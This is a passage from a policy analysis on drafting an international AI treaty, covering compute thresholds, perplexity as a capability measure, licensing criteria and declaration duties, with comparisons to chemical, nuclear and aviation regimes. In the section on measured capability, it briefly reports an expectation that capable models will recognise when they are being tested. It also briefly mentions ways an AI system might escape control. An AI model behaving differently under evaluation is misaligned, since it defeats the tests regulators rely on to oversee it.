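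The low threshold makes the rule hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. A threshold of 1,024 chips would be easier to police, but an owner with slightly fewer could break the ban in 11 days without having declared any chips.

A chip count also applies regardless of what the chips are for. Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among the clusters they cover, so weather services and physics laboratories would have to declare machines that never train a language model. Their wording also leaves a small gap at exactly 16 H100-equivalents, the size of two eight-chip servers. Covered clusters have more than 16, while chips that may stay unmonitored must number less than 16. The text should state which rule applies at 16.

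### How a fixed limit goes out of date

A fixed limit loosens as algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for a given ability. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *k* each year, the limit becomes ten times looser in ln 10 ÷ ln *k* years. The three-fold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues assume comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. The six-fold and ten-fold rows below use hypothetical rates to show the effect of faster progress.

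| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until a fixed limit is ten times looser | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match after three years, in today's terms | Time until one H100 can do the work of 16 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.5 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.2 years |

Treaties often take three years or more from agreed text to entry into force, so the training limit negotiators choose may be badly out of date before it binds anyone. Governments could lower it regularly, but they would also have to lower the size threshold for chip clusters. If they cut that threshold to a third each year, it would reach a single H100 in two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor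 these and think it would be wrong to try.

There is reason to plan for more than a three-fold rate. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported that improvement in how well the company's models predict text had accelerated steeply that year. He attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, so it does not reflect algorithmic progress alone. But he also thought AI systems could produce a burst of fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027.

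Newer models don't necessarily take more computation to train than older ones. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered GPT-4, from 2023, but missed two near-frontier models from 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A separate post-training limit matters because reinforcement learning lets developers improve a model greatly after its initial long training run. Distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, is harder to cover. On a plain reading of the MIRI draft, running the larger model to produce the training data does not count, because it adjusts no parameters. The secretariat's list of permitted techniques also covers ways of generating data, so it could exclude distillation from the most capable models. But the list applies only to runs above 10²² FLOP, and anyone could distill below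 that.

### Measured capability and OpenAI's proposal

A limit on what models can do would avoid most of these problems if anyone could apply it in time. But tests need a trained model, so a banned model would already exist, and could be stolen, before the results came in. Pachocki also expects more capable models to get better at recognizing when they are being tested, which would make the results less reliable. The Miotti draft's ban on human-level AI is a limit of this kind, but the draft doesn't include a test for human level.

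Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants legislation to use capability as a criterion. His proposal of 30 November 2026 would let regulators block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* adds that he suggested companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Regulators would need a way to measure capability to apply either rule, and OpenAI has offered one.

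The measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text that it has not trained on. The model reads a test text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has *N* tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ

Lower scores mean better prediction, and zero would be perfect. According to OpenAI, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, the company's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 means a model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent, and 0.76 means 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which ones.

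He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could monitor models to an agreed standard. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human ability, and said these limits could change as safety methods improve. Neither post gives a number for the first limit. Altman and Brockman also leave out any role for governments, as Faisal (2026) observes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

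A fixed treaty limit on perplexity would account for better algorithms as well as larger computers, so it would not loosen each time someone found a more efficient way to do the initial training. A staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal capacity and preferred perplexity to computation alone. Developers can also track perplexity during a run, so a license could require them to stop at a given value.

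The score does not measure anything that happens after that first computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and models that reason step by step. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges the problem. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

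Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models read the same text, one in tokens averaging 4 bytes and the other in tokens averaging 3.6 bytes. If the first scores 0.80, the second scores 0.72, because it makes more predictions, which are easier on average. That gap is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with OpenAI's tokenizer, and reported 0.819. For comparisons more generally, its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring bits per byte, which removes the effect of token length.

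Companies normally want a low perplexity score, but under a legal limit they would want a high one, and they could get it by choosing a test text that their model predicts badly. OpenAI's published scores were measured on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot check. An international body would therefore need its own secret test text, covering several languages and kinds of writing, and would have to replace it regularly. Even then, officials would not know which abilities to expect at a given score. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted them beforehand. For now, perplexity is more useful as a condition in a license, alongside other tests, than as the rule that decides who needs one.

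### Developer size

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful systems, as American law does with banks and insurers, instead of using model-based triggers. It argues that a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, which a count of training operations misses. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that a regulator could keep such a count up to date. A company's size changes more slowly than its methods, and accountants already measure size.

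Their proposal is for an American statute and fits a treaty less well. A government laboratory may have no revenue and a secret budget, and small companies can rent large numbers of chips for a few months. A prohibition also has to apply to everyone, because a banned run is as dangerous at a small company as at a large one.

Anthropic's framework for US legislation combines the two approaches. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. If Larkfield earned $200 million and spent $700 million, it could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP without being covered. This exemption may be a reasonable way to protect young companies in a domestic law, which legislators can amend. In a treaty, rival governments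 would scrutinize each exemption, and a state could divide a national project among several small companies to stay below the revenue and spending thresholds.

Different duties can have different triggers. Chip counts work best for deciding which facilities must be declared, and computation for deciding which training runs must be declared or banned. A developer's size could determine whether it has company-wide duties, such as protecting models from theft. Governments that already regulate AI, including the EU and some US states, also use computation thresholds, but set their own figures.

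### Who may change the limits, and how fast

Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General of the treaty's secretariat can immediately change the training limits, the size of covered clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can refuse.

The Director-General's power to change a limit for 30 days makes little difference against steady progress in algorithms. If efficiency triples each year, a limit becomes about 9 percent looser in 30 days, and if it grows sixfold, about 16 percent. The power is useful against sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The draft does not say whether the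 Director-General may reissue a change that has lapsed. If so, one official could keep a limit in force indefinitely over a founding member's objection, and if not, a single veto would end the protection after 30 days.

Under the Miotti draft, the parties review the prohibition threshold at a yearly conference, starting one year after the treaty enters into force. By the first meeting, the limit would already be three or six times looser. The parties may "discuss possible changes", but the articles on these meetings set no voting rule and give the discussion no legal effect. The power to adjust both limits belongs to the agency that states have yet to negotiate. Without a special procedure, the ordinary treaty rule applies, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Parties could end up with different limits, and companies would have a reason to move to states with laxer ones.

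Existing treaties differ in how quickly they can update their controls. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding a group of nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's control lists, and the change took effect 20 months later, in June 2020. Over that period a training limit would become about 6 times looser at the three-fold annual rate and 20 times looser at the six-fold rate. The Montreal Protocol (1987), which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a faster procedure. Two thirds of its parties, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, can tighten the cuts on chemicals already covered, and the decision binds every party about six months after formal notice.

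Washington and Beijing would probably refuse to let other states outvote them. They might accept a schedule that lowers the limit automatically, because both would know the figures before they signed. Under such a schedule, a veto could block a pause in the reductions but not the reductions themselves. If the prohibition threshold started at 10²⁴ and were divided by three each year, it would be 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 3.7 × 10²² after three. After just over four years it would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²², so the schedule would have to lower both.

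National laws have to follow these changes. A statute that copies the treaty's figure will need an amendment each time the figure falls, so it is better to refer to the figure currently in force. Some parliaments will object that this lets foreign officials change the scope of a criminal offense. A compromise is for each new figure to take effect at home only after a minister publishes it. The statute also needs a rule for runs in progress. If Larkfield is halfway through a lawful run when the limit drops below the run's planned total, the company must know whether it may finish, has to stop, or can apply for a license to continue.

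## Writing the licensing duty: common minimum criteria or national discretion

Thresholds determine who must apply for a license. The shortest licensing clause would read "each Party shall establish a licensing system", which leaves each state to decide what the license covers, when a company needs it, who grants it and what applicants must prove. It does little harm if states give the decision to different offices, but if they differ widely on what applicants must prove, a developer refused in one country can apply in a less demanding one.

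### What the license covers

A license can cover the developer, the training run, the data center or the finished model. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sketches three licenses that an international standard could require every state to adopt. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments from Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, also has three licenses, but they divide up these areas differently.

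| What the license covers | Trager and colleagues | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Above about 10²⁴ FLOP, with control of later access to the model | Above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Developer | Companies that train with more than a set amount of computation | No separate license |
| Data center | Above about 1,000 data-center chips | Above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, roughly 100 H100s |
| Products that use the model | No separate license | Every application, with automatic approval if it adds no significant ability |

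A developer license suits matters that change slowly, such as security and the company's compliance record, which officials check when they issue the license and again at renewal. But a company with a good record could then start a dangerous training run that nobody had examined. Licensing each run would prevent this, though it would multiply the paperwork because developers keep training the same model in stages. The simplest rule is one license per model that lists the permitted training stages and requires an amendment for any others.

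Under the data center license that Trager and colleagues propose, chip owners could not serve unlicensed companies or projects, and they would have to account for the chips they buy and report customers who train frontier models. These rules would reach a foreign developer that rents capacity, but they would add much less oversight of a company like Larkfield, which owns its 20,000 chips and would be reporting on itself.

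ControlAI's application license has the widest scope, covering anyone who builds a product on a licensed model. Most of them would be approved automatically, but the brief does not specify who decides whether a change adds a significant ability. A treaty can leave the licensing of products to national law, but it should at least require licenses for developers and training runs, because a developer's precautions matter from the moment training begins.

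### Before training, before internal use or before release

Before training there is no model to test, but officials can still examine the plan, the site's security and the procedure for stopping the run. Trager and colleagues would have developers submit the training procedure, data and hardware in advance, and would give regulators the technical means to check that the project ran on that hardware.

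A company can test a model as it takes shape, but its staff can also start using the model then, for instance to write software or help train its successor. A law that requires a license only for release doesn't cover this period, which lasts as long as the company likes. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues for licensing and independent tests before deployment, because insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for harm afterwards, and nobody could after a catastrophe. The same reasoning supports an earlier check, because even before release a thief could steal a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

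Nuclear regulators handle the problem in stages. The Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) requires a safety assessment before a plant's construction, another before it starts operating, and more throughout its life. Larkfield's license could likewise allow training up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then require a pause for tests, with further decisions by the authority before staff use the model and before release. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, each day of delay wastes about $1 million of Larkfield's capacity, unless the company has other work for the chips. The license should therefore fix the stopping points in advance and give the authority a deadline for each decision.

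### Who grants the license

ControlAI proposes turning the existing AI safety institutes into independent regulators, with a board that sets thresholds and can order a model's shutdown. The institutes already employ people who can test models. However, they have little enforcement experience, and companies that now cooperate voluntarily might become more guarded with a regulator that can refuse them a license.

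In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the US Congress should create a new expert agency. They note that the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and a limit on an OpenAI release that the White House reportedly pressed for, both ended within weeks through informal negotiations. Under a licensing statute, the companies would have had published criteria to meet, and the public could have read the reasons for the decision.

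Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed a self-regulatory organization modeled on FINRA, which oversees American broker-dealers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments certify several competing private bodies. A developer that met its chosen body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm, and the body could withdraw it. Competition might produce better rules, but it would also let developers choose the most lenient body. A company that stayed outside would lack this protection but would break no law, so the scheme could supply auditors for a licensing system but not replace the license.

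A license also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic's draft bill in the United States would put it on the government, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*.

The treaty should require that the licensing office be separate from any ministry that promotes the AI industry and that it can refuse, suspend and revoke licenses, but the treaty need not name the office. It should also rule out approval by silence, which the website version of the MIRI draft allows.

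### What the applicant has to prove

Most proposals combine security, tests for dangerous abilities, a safety case, incident reports and an outside audit.

An intruder who copies a model can remove its safety filters and train it further. The security criterion has to specify which intruders the defenses must stop, because measures that defeat a criminal gang may not defeat a foreign intelligence service. If the treaty requires only "appropriate" security, each state can prepare only for the weaker one. Auditors have more practice checking security than the other criteria. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that American inspectors already check the cybersecurity of nuclear plants.

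Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to turn into a rule. The same review cites Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that area, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions is not the same as helping a novice make a weapon. A licensing rule could therefore clear a model for that danger if it does poorly, and require a more expensive study, such as a randomized trial with untrained people, if it does well. Clearing a model this way is safe only if the testers drew out its best performance, so they should be able to fine-tune it and examine its inner workings, as someone who stole it could.

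For a safety case, the authority has to set a maximum level of risk. For reactors, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to the core. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure records of pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable records for the ways an AI system might escape control, so a similar figure in an AI treaty would look more exact than it was. Britain's AI institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI have published a template for cyberattacks based on the simpler claim that the model is unable to carry them out. As models improve, that claim will no longer be true, and developers will have to show that their safeguards hold.

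A licensing criterion can also be impossible to meet. Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote in 2023 that developers should ideally have to prove they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but conceded that developers cannot do so in practice. A state that required this proof for a license would in effect ban the models covered by the requirement.

Incident reporting applies after the license takes effect. The treaty text needs to list the reportable events, set a deadline and name who receives the reports, or companies will report late and selectively.

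Developers know their models best, but they have an interest in finding few problems. Outside auditors can have a similar conflict of interest. Where private firms do the audits, as they could under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a firm that a developer picks and pays has a reason to please that developer, so the authority should choose the auditor and bill the applicant. Auditors of management could copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose visiting teams read documents and interview staff to judge whether a nuclear plant's employees take safety seriously.

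### How much four other treaties fixed

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that almost all of these jurisdictions address the same four functions in their AI rules, in similar terms, but differ on nearly everything else. A quarter of the instruments apply to a single sector, such as finance, and an AI failure that causes no suspicious transaction, data breach or service outage may trigger none of their duties. A treaty that only listed topics to regulate would probably produce the same pattern. The alternative is to set minimum criteria that every national authority must apply, while leaving each free to be stricter. Article XI of the Miotti draft protects states' freedom to be stricter but sets no compulsory minimum criteria.

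Several treaties already oblige states to license or authorize an activity. The Outer Space Treaty is the least specific of them. Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its national space activities and says those of private bodies require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party to the Treaty." It sets no criteria, requires no reports and creates no body to check compliance. It also does not say which state is the appropriate one when a company, its satellite and its launch site belong to different countries. Britain passed a general law on private space activities only in 1986, and France in 2008. The wording still gave governments a basis for regulating their companies' activities abroad. In December 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission refused to authorize four tiny satellites from Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up,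 because it doubited that anyone could track them reliably. Swarm launched them from India a month later. The commission was able to make it pay $900,000 because Swarm was still an American company that needed American licenses.

The Montreal Protocol's Article 4B, which the parties added in 1997 after a wave of smuggling, obliges each party to "establish and implement a system for licensing the import and export" of ozone-depleting chemicals. States choose the form, the fee and the grounds for refusal. Each must report its system to the treaty's secretariat, which circulates a list of those that have done so, making missing systems easy to spot. A common fund paid for ozone offices and customs training in poorer countries, and nearly every party now has a system. However, licensing only controls people who apply for a license. In 2018 scientists measuring the air reported that emissions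 of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen since about 2012, and others later traced much of the rise to eastern China. The producers had not told any authority.

Article 7 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires national law to provide for safety requirements, "a system of licensing with regard to nuclear installations", a ban on operating without a license, inspections, and enforcement that includes suspending and revoking licenses. Article 8 requires an effective separation between the regulator and bodies that promote nuclear energy. Each state decides what its safety requirements contain. Every three years the parties report to one another and answer questions, with no penalty for poor answers.

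Japan joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety at the start, but from 2001 its regulator was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Three rounds of peer review between 2002 and 2008 did not change this arrangement. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a commission of the Japanese parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, and in 2012 Japan set up a separate regulator. Switzerland then proposed amending the convention to include binding design standards for new plants. The parties could not agree on the amendment and in 2015 adopted a non-binding declaration.

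Aviation licensing has common minimum standards. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention (1944), states must recognize one another's aircraft certificates and crew licenses if the requirements behind them are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the convention. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can adopt standards by a two-thirds vote. A state may depart from a standard if it notifies the others, which may then refuse to recognize its certificates. China's aviation law, for example, recognizes foreign crew licenses only if they meet ICAO's minimum.

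For decades nobody systematically checked whether states applied the standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing foreign regulators in 1992, and ICAO made its own audits compulsory in 1999. Both examine the regulator, not individual airlines. In January 2014 the FAA downgraded India, partly because its regulator had too few inspectors. Indian airlines could not add flights to the United States until India regained its rating in April 2015, after its government had approved 75 more inspector posts. ICAO issued a public warning about Thailand in 2015 and kept it in place for more than two years, until Thailand had fixed its airline licensing.

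Aviation offers the best evidence for common minimum criteria, but an AI treaty would lack two of aviation's advantages. A government can stop a foreign airline from landing, but a foreign developer can serve customers in that country over the internet. ICAO's standards also draw on decades of accident investigations, and AI regulators have no such record.

### Certifying states instead of companies

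Trager and colleagues propose applying the aviation method to AI. An International AI Organization would agree standards with national regulators, then assess each country's laws and its regulator's ability to enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, already assesses countries on eleven practical outcomes as well as their laws. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to those countries. Certification could itself require a country to enforce these restrictions, so governments would not need to find the political will to punish a rival in each case.

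The organization would certify states rather than developers, mainly to protect secrets. Inspectors who examined the leading developers could learn their algorithms and training methods, which under this proposal only the home regulator would see. But the organization would see mostly what the regulator chose to show it. A treaty could reduce this problem by letting examiners pick licensing files at random and read the reasons for each decision, without seeing the model itself.

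States without their own regulator could ask the organization to monitor their companies, but the states would remain responsible for penalties. Aviation has a precedent for such help. After a 2016 audit found serious problems in the Kyrgyz Republic, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

Trager and colleagues' proposal excludes AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, would ideally cover these systems too. Trager and colleagues also concede that the great powers' interests diverge more in AI than in aviation, and they suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. But the system relies on access to large markets, and it is hard to see such an organization withdrawing certification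 from the United States. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key market left, others might follow.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also builds on national regimes but gives its proposed agency more power to monitor and inspect frontier AI. National authorities might eventually have to approve large runs in advance, audit data centers and arrange independent evaluations throughout training. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, from November 2026, prefers the aviation model to the nuclear one because AI is already part of daily life, while governments kept nuclear technology secret from the start. It also notes that the firms offering to audit AI models want a globally recognized benchmark, but none exists. Certifiers would also lack a recognized benchmark for dangerous-capability tests, so they could begin by checking the regulator's legal powers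 and staff, security audits and incident reports, which they can already do.

### Lax rules, captured regulators, scarce reviewers and open models

A state might attract data centers by promising easy licenses. Common minimum criteria limit how lenient it can be, and *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, recommends cutting trade with countries whose rules are too lax or go unenforced. Common criteria can also lower standards, because governments with large AI industries will press for low minimums and others may see no reason to exceed them. The parties therefore need a way to raise the criteria without a new round of ratification.

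Regulators can also come to serve the companies they license, a failure known as capture. They depend on the companies for knowledge and often for future jobs, and large developers can afford paperwork that keeps smaller rivals out. Japan's experience supports the objection and shows that foreign reviewers who can only ask questions are a weak remedy. Separate ministries, published reasons for every decision and limits on officials moving to companies would help, as would examiners whose findings carry consequences. Regulators would still depend on the companies for knowledge, which is a reason to pay for public testers.

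The shortage of reviewers limits what a licensing duty can achieve. An authority with 20 qualified reviewers that assigns four to each application for eight weeks can decide about 32 cases a year. That might be enough for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP in most countries, but it would be far too few at the Miotti draft's lower limit of 10²¹ FLOP. Private auditors and shared evaluations let the same staff handle more cases, but it would be better to reserve full review for the largest runs and require only a declaration for smaller ones.

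The objection about open models, whose parameters anyone can download, is the hardest to answer. Trager and colleagues propose that regulators require measures against unauthorized copying and impermissible fine-tuning. An openly published model cannot meet those conditions, so a strict reading would bar open release of any licensed model. Universities and small companies that depend on such models would lose the most. Supporters of licensing can reply that a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it. A workable compromise is to license the training of open and closed models on the same terms, and allow open release only after testers have tried to strip out the safeguards and fine-tune the model for harm. This would keep smaller open models legal but would probably end open release at the frontier if the tests went badly.

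### One application in two countries

In this invented example, a developer called Larkfield prepares one license application to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Its home country, Arden, has strict rules, while neighboring Corvia wants to attract investment.

| In Larkfield's application | Arden's own rules | Corvia's own rules | Common floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses tested against criminals only | Not enough | Accepts a written description | Outside test against a state attacker within the past year |
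| Dangerous-capability tests by its own staff | Not enough | Accepts | Independent testers who can fine-tune the model |
| Safety case that names who can stop the run | Finds the argument weak | Does not ask for one | Written case, which each authority judges |
| Incident reports within 30 days | Requires 72 hours | Has no rule | 72 hours |

In the case without common minimum criteria, Arden refuses Larkfield a license. Larkfield then sets up a subsidiary in Corvia, where it gets a license in two weeks and rents 20,000 chips. Nearly four months after starting the training run, it has the model that Arden refused to license, and customers in Arden can use it online. Both governments have met the duty to "establish a licensing system", so neither has grounds for complaint under the treaty.

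Under the common minimum criteria, Corvia must refuse too. Larkfield pays for the security test, admits outside evaluators and shortens its reporting deadline, then applies again in both countries. Corvia now grants the license. Arden is entitled to refuse again, and does, because its reviewers still find the safety case unconvincing. The criteria remove differences that officials can check from documents, but the two countries can still judge the same safety case differently.

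Export control groups have a partial answer in what Trager and colleagues call the "no undercut" policy, which makes it harder for a buyer that one member has refused to find a willing seller in another. A licensing treaty could borrow it with a clause along these lines:

"A national authority shall refuse a license unless the applicant meets every criterion in Annex A. A Party may set stricter criteria. Before granting a license that another Party has refused for substantially the same training run, the authority shall consult that Party and give it written reasons."

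The words "shall refuse" matter most, because if the text told authorities only to "take into account" the annex, Corvia could lawfully issue the license even after finding that Larkfield had missed three of the criteria. Under the consultation rule, Corvia would not have to follow Arden's view of the safety case, but it would have to answer Arden's objections in writing, and certifiers could read the reply.

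## Writing the declaration duty for training runs and compute facilities

A national authority that licenses a developer learns about its training runs, but other governments learn about them only if the treaty obliges that authority to share the information. The treaty normally sets a declaration deadline only for the state, so the national statute has to set an earlier one for companies to give officials time to check the figures.

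### The MIRI draft's terms

Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, a state must report any training run above the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP to the secretariat before the run begins, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Scher and colleagues would let the secretariat's staff examine the code and data at the training site or through a secure channel, with a log of who looked at the data. If the state gives them too little access, the secretariat may refuse the run. It may also request further documents, and it approves in advance a set of small changes the developer may make during the run. Before giving written approval, the American and Chinese inspectors check that the code uses only permitted techniques. The secretariat can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and for the finished model.

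Article V requires each state to compile a register of its chip clusters above the 16-H100 limit. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, the network links between them, and serial numbers or other unique identifiers where they exist.

| Event | What the state owes the secretariat | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Run above 10²² FLOP | Code, data and FLOP estimate | Before the start |
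| Small change approved in advance | Notice of the change | When the developer makes it |
| State discovers a run above the thresholds | Report, and a halt to the run | None given |
| Agreement enters into force | First register of chips | Within 120 days |
| Register in place | Updated register | At least every 90 days |
| Planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad | Notice, then a wait for approval | 14 days before |
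| Emergency transfer | Notice, also to the Executive Council | As soon as practicable |
| Chips break or become surplus | Destruction under supervision, with a certificate | None; they count as working until then |

The phrase "prior to initiation" would allow a state to report a training run an hour before it starts. The inspectors could still withhold approval, but a fixed notice period would avoid disputes over timing. The duty to announce transfers has no minimum size, so on a literal reading the sale of a single H100 needs 14 days' notice and international approval. The text should limit this duty to chips that enter or leave a registered cluster.

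The deadline for the first register also conflicts with Scher and colleagues' timetable for finding chips. They expect authorities to locate clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those above 100 within 100 days, but allow about two years for the rest. A register due on day 120 would therefore leave out some small clusters. A state that finds one later should not be in breach if it reports the cluster promptly.

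Article V of the Miotti draft, which makes states report large concentrations of chips, is much lighter. It asks only for the chips' amount and locations. It does not define "large", set a date or interval for reports, or require states to list serial numbers or declare individual training runs. A ministry could probably compile such a report in a few weeks. But the article also requires the procedure to make it possible to detect secret facilities, which a list of amounts and locations would not do. If a state reported 1,024 chips at one site two years running, nobody could tell from the reports whether they were the same chips or replacements for a set that had moved elsewhere.

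Scher and colleagues sketch an intermediate step to prepare for their full agreement. Once a year, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other the purpose and abilities of their most consequential AI systems, the hardware that runs them, and the location and capacity of their data centers. They would leave out model parameters and algorithms.

### How states declare chemicals

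The Chemical Weapons Convention has had a working declaration system since 1997. The convention's international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), explains the forms and deadlines in its *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022).

The convention sorts the most important chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no use except as weapons, and has stricter rules. Schedule 2 chemicals have modest commercial uses, while industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. A site must declare a Schedule 2 chemical if it produces, processes or consumes more than 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne in a year, depending on the chemical. For Schedule 3 only production counts, and the threshold is 30 tonnes. Inspectors visit only sites above higher thresholds, which are ten times the declaration threshold for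 Schedule 2, according to the UK government, and 200 tonnes for Schedule 3.

A state files its first declaration within 30 days of joining. After that, it reports by the end of March what each site did in the previous calendar year, and by early November what each site expects to do in the next one. If a site later adds an activity to its plans, the state must declare that activity at least five days before it starts.

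According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* guidance, the national authority sends companies a legal notice with a deadline, and they enter their figures in an online database. The authority must then submit the national figures to the OPCW by the end of March. Companies also have to forecast their activity for the coming year, which guidance from the UK government (2025) says can be "an extremely difficult task for companies". They can file again if their work turns out substantially different. A company that expects no declarable activity at a site must say so expressly.

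States declare individual sites, but they also report national totals for each scheduled chemical, including how much they traded with each country. These totals do not identify companies or shipments. The OPCW compares one state's reported exports with the other's reported imports, and the two often disagree. The handbook describes errors in production figures as relatively rare but mismatches in trade figures as a major, long-standing problem. Some states lack laws that let officials collect the data, and some traders and customs officers do not know the rules. Shipments that leave in December and arrive in January can be counted in different years, and clerks confuse units of weight. States also understood "import" and "export" differently, and they agreed on voluntary definitions only in 2008.

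### What carries over to computation

Advance and final reports would work as well for training runs as for chemicals, because officials could compare the plan with the result. Separate thresholds for declaring and inspecting would also suit training runs. The MIRI draft requires both reporting and approval at 10²² FLOP, so officials would not see runs just below that size. A lower reporting threshold would let them see smaller runs, but a 1,024-chip cluster could complete dozens of 10²¹ FLOP runs a day. At that level, it would be more practical for developers to send a quarterly list of the models they had trained.

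The chemical rules also count a substance that a factory makes and uses up within one process, provided it is stable enough to separate out. By the same logic, a developer that trains a model only to generate training data for a second model, and then deletes the first, should declare both.

The convention's definition of capacity is useful too. OPCW's *Industrial Declarations* (2008) defines it as the output a plant has reached in test runs optimized for maximum quantity, or a calculated figure if no test exists. A chip register can likewise record the manufacturer's rated speed, and the training-run declarations can record actual use.

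The annual declaration schedule used for chemical plants does not suit compute facilities. Inspectors can weigh the stocks at a chemical plant, but chips can switch from running a chatbot to training a new model in minutes. Afterward, logs that the operator controls are almost the only evidence at the site of how many operations the chips performed. National law therefore has to require operators to keep those logs, perhaps for five years.

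National totals are also much less informative for training runs than for chemicals. A state that reported 10²⁵ FLOP of training in a year might have hosted a thousand lawful runs of 10²² FLOP or five banned ones of 2 × 10²⁴. States should therefore declare runs individually. Totals are still useful for chip stocks, because officials can compare them with chip sales.

### Before the run, after it, or both

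A report after the run gives an accurate count but comes too late to stop a banned one. A report beforehand allows a refusal, but it relies on estimates and reveals a project while rivals can still react to it, which makes its secrecy important. The chemical convention requires both kinds of report, and an AI treaty should do the same. Article IV of the MIRI draft asks for an estimate but has no duty to file a final count. A drafter could add one along these lines:

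"Each Party shall declare every covered training run to the Secretariat at least 30 days before it begins. The Party shall correct the declaration if the estimated total rises by more than one tenth, and shall report the actual total within 14 days after the run ends."

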